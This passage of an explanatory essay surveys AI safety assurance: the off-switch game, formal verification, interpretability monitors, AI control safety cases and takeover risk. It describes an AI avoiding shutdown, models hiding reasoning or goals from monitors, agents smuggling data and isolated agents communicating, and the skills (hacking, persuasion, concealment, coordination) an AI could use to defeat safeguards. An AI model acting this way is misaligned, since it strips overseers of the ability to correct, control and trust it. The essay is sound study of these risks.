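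The original calculation also assumes that the owner knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops that assumption. Even if the owner is perfectly rational, the AI sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because it has seen something the owner has not. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer to the owner less.

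Assistance games have moved beyond examples with two outcomes. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues built a Minecraft assistant that had to work out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures a player wanted. The assistant used a neural network to predict the player's next moves and wishes, and searched for actions that would help under many of the possibilities. Human players needed fewer actions to finish with its help. This is good evidence that the approach can handle a large number of possible goals, but the off-switch theorem applies to an ideal player, which a trained network only approximates.

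### What verification achieved in 2026

Formal verification used to cost too much for almost any commercial product. Researchers in Australia needed about 20 person-years to verify the fewer than 10,000 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes the recent excitement about verification mainly to AI, because coding agents produce programs that nobody fully understands and also make proofs much easier to write.

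*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the largest example so far. Working with Theorem, a verification company, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

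These libraries already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether anything breaks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude proved that 239 such programs finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could have established this. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

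The proofs cover only the test programs, not every way another program might use the libraries. They also assume that a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system match their mathematical descriptions. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to describe. A week later, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reported what he believes is the first published computer-checked proof covering everything a Linux process does while running a complete x86 program of a common type.

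Now that proofs take little effort to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, say the bottleneck has moved to the specification and the model. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that requires only that the output be in order. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the field but doesn't feel confident in a system just because it has been formally verified.

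None of this work concerns how a neural network behaves. Anthropic could in principle prove that the software running Claude never crashes, whatever the prompt. That proof would hold whether Claude gave a cake recipe or instructions for making nerve gas. Unlike crashing, helping a terrorist has no exact definition that a proof could use.

### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers can prove some things about neural networks. For an image classifier, they typically prove that its answer for a particular photograph will stay the same if the brightness of each pixel changes by less than 1%. The verifier sends a range of values through the network instead of a single value and works out the range of possible outputs.

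The ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two units each pass it on unchanged, and the output is the first unit's value minus the second's. The output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges gives a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half narrows this to −0.5 to 0.5, and more splitting narrows it further, but the number of cases grows quickly. If each unit can be on or off, a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

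In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of the neural networks in an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 units. Later verifiers have handled image networks with millions of parameters, but they usually check only small changes to one picture at a time.

A language model is harder to verify, partly because it is far larger. Small changes to a picture also rarely change what it shows, whereas adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification could use a second neural network to recognise concepts that nobody can define exactly. The theorem would then be about what the second network recognises, so an unsafe answer that fooled it would count as safe.

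Understanding a network makes proofs about it easier. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues showed this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using tiny transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. They could prove how accurate a transformer was by trying every input, but understanding how it worked let them write much shorter proofs. Small errors they couldn't explain still added up and weakened the results. Gross and Agrawal also worked on Anthropic's library proofs. Verification reached widely used software within about two years, but there is still no comparable proof about any commercial language model.

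### What interpretability can add

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network. If researchers could explain a large model completely, they might be able to prove much more about it, but two of the leading teams have stopped making complete explanation their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

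Lindsey's reasons include a new danger. Developers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning out. Monitors that read a model's internal activity could detect reasoning it doesn't write down. Anthropic already uses some, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

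One such tool estimates how a model's internal state partway through its calculation affects the words it will produce, and translates that state into a list of concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported an improved version that groups similar states and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It was better than the original at revealing the intermediate ideas a model used in its reasoning, though they present this as an early result.

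If a tool like this showed the idea of concealment while a model was writing a reassuring report, the developer would have good reason to investigate. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the tool may have missed something. Researchers can estimate how often it misses by training models to have hidden goals and counting how many of those goals it finds, but a goal that arose by accident might be harder to find than one they put there.

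When misbehaviour is rare, most alarms are also false. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of deceptive episodes and wrongly flags one honest episode in 1,000. If one episode in 100,000 is deceptive, then in a million episodes the monitor catches nine of the ten deceptive ones and raises about 1,000 false alarms. The monitor is useful to a company with enough staff to check every alarm, but it still misses one deceptive episode, so it falls far short of proof that the system is safe.

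### The objection that a proof covers only its model

Andrew Dickson makes the critics' case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. The threats people worry about most, such as an engineered virus or the manipulation of a population, involve systems too complex to model well. Even a good model needs accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which nobody has for a human body, let alone a society. Dickson also doubts that AI will help enough with these problems before it becomes dangerous itself.

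A sound calculation can give a badly wrong answer if it rests on a false assumption. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it fueled the explosion, and checking their arithmetic more carefully would not have revealed the mistake.

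Computers have failed in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In some memory chips, for instance, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the values stored in the next row. The usual mathematical description of memory leaves out this effect.

One of Dalrymple and colleagues' three replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most one in a million at each step, a guarantee that holds within the model holds in reality with a probability of at least 99% over 10,000 steps. Over a million steps, that minimum falls to 37%. This is an honest way to state a guarantee, but it supports Dickson's view that guarantees about the real world will be weak or short-lived.

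They also argue that an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so good enough models of it must be possible. But a proof of safety has to cover every route an attacker could take, while the attacker needs to predict only the one it chooses. The AI's predictions may also be inside a network that nobody can inspect.

Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit. A company that relies on tests also assumes that users will behave as the testers did. Critics can examine an explicit assumption and find any mistake in it, as a second team might have found the mistake about the lithium.

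The argument looks different for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, both of which need only a small world model. But a proof about the synthesiser would not show that the list of pathogens was complete, or that nobody could later join harmless pieces into something dangerous.

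In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency adopted this approach in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by David Dalrymple, who was lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Experts, with help from AI, would write the world model and specification for one job, such as balancing an electricity grid. A powerful AI would then propose a controller with a proof, which a simple checker would accept or reject. The programme is intended for uses where engineers already have good models, so even complete success would not prove general-purpose chatbots safe.

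Other researchers want agents to build the world model as they learn. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn to predict its surroundings while building a simpler, symbolic version of its model that a verifier can analyse. Researchers can already measure how much some of these simplified versions differ from the originals. The measurement is most reliable in situations the agent has met before, but the worst accidents may happen in new ones.

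### Safety cases as a weaker alternative

Developers who cannot formally prove that an AI system is safe can still make a safety case, which breaks a claim such as "this model will not escape" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The evidence can include proofs, tests, monitoring records and expert judgement. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people.

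*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, shows how one might deal with a danger close to Russell's red line on self-copying. In its example, a company uses an AI agent internally and wants to show that it won't smuggle out sensitive data. The company asks a team of experts to build versions of the agent that try as hard as they can to smuggle data out of a copy of the real working environment, and measures how often the safeguards fail. The argument rests on three claims: that the experts made the agent about as good at smuggling as it could be, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and that the company allowed a margin for error when it turned the results into a forecast.

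The argument holds only if all three claims are true. If the company is 95% sure of each and the doubts are independent, it can be only 86% sure of the whole argument. The July break-in, in which isolated agents still communicated, is a reason for particular caution about the second claim.

Existing safety cases reach modest conclusions. In 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, partly because the model was not capable of doing much damage unnoticed. This was a judgement about one model, but Anthropic published its reasoning for outsiders to criticise, which is better than releasing a model without explanation.

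No safety case can be more certain than the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a developer calculates that its system meets Russell's limit of a one in 100 million chance of extinction per year, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake. If the annual risk would be 1% in that case, this possibility alone adds a risk of one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times the limit. The same problem applies to a computer-checked proof, because checking the proof doesn't show that its model of the world is right. For the most extreme harms, a developer would need almost complete confidence in its assumptions, and no current method provides that for a general-purpose AI.

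### What may stay unknown

Geoffrey Irving, one of Korbak's co-authors, was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and now holds the same post at Resolution, a nonprofit. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50%. He does not claim the figure is precise. He chose it because he expects several of the most basic disagreements about AI safety to stay open until it is too late to change course.

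According to a summary of the essay, *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks an AI would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning together with other agents. He says AI companies deliberately train for very similar abilities. Each skill would undermine a different part of a safety argument. Hacking exploits flaws that the world model leaves out, and persuasion gets staff to help the AI bypass the safeguards. Concealment makes tests and monitors less informative, and coordination can make safeguards that looked independent fail together.

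In June, Irving told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that the companies' alignment plans could plausibly work, but nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" when models surpass human intelligence. If he is right, good results from today's models may not carry over to much more capable systems, because people can check the answers of today's models but may be unable to check those of the later systems. The only way to test this directly would be to build such a system and see what it does.

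Irving's argument for a pause rests only on the claim that nobody can show the risk to be low, which is weaker than the claim that the risk is 50%. The argument is therefore less affected by the fair criticism that 50% is what people say when they don't know, and that ignorance isn't evidence of danger.

Some mathematicians hope to improve our understanding of AI safety. Just after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was giving up research to work on AI safety, and in September he said he was founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers, who joined its advisory panel, reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that the institute aims to give the subject a better theoretical foundation. But Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do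 far more to reduce the risk, especially in the short term.
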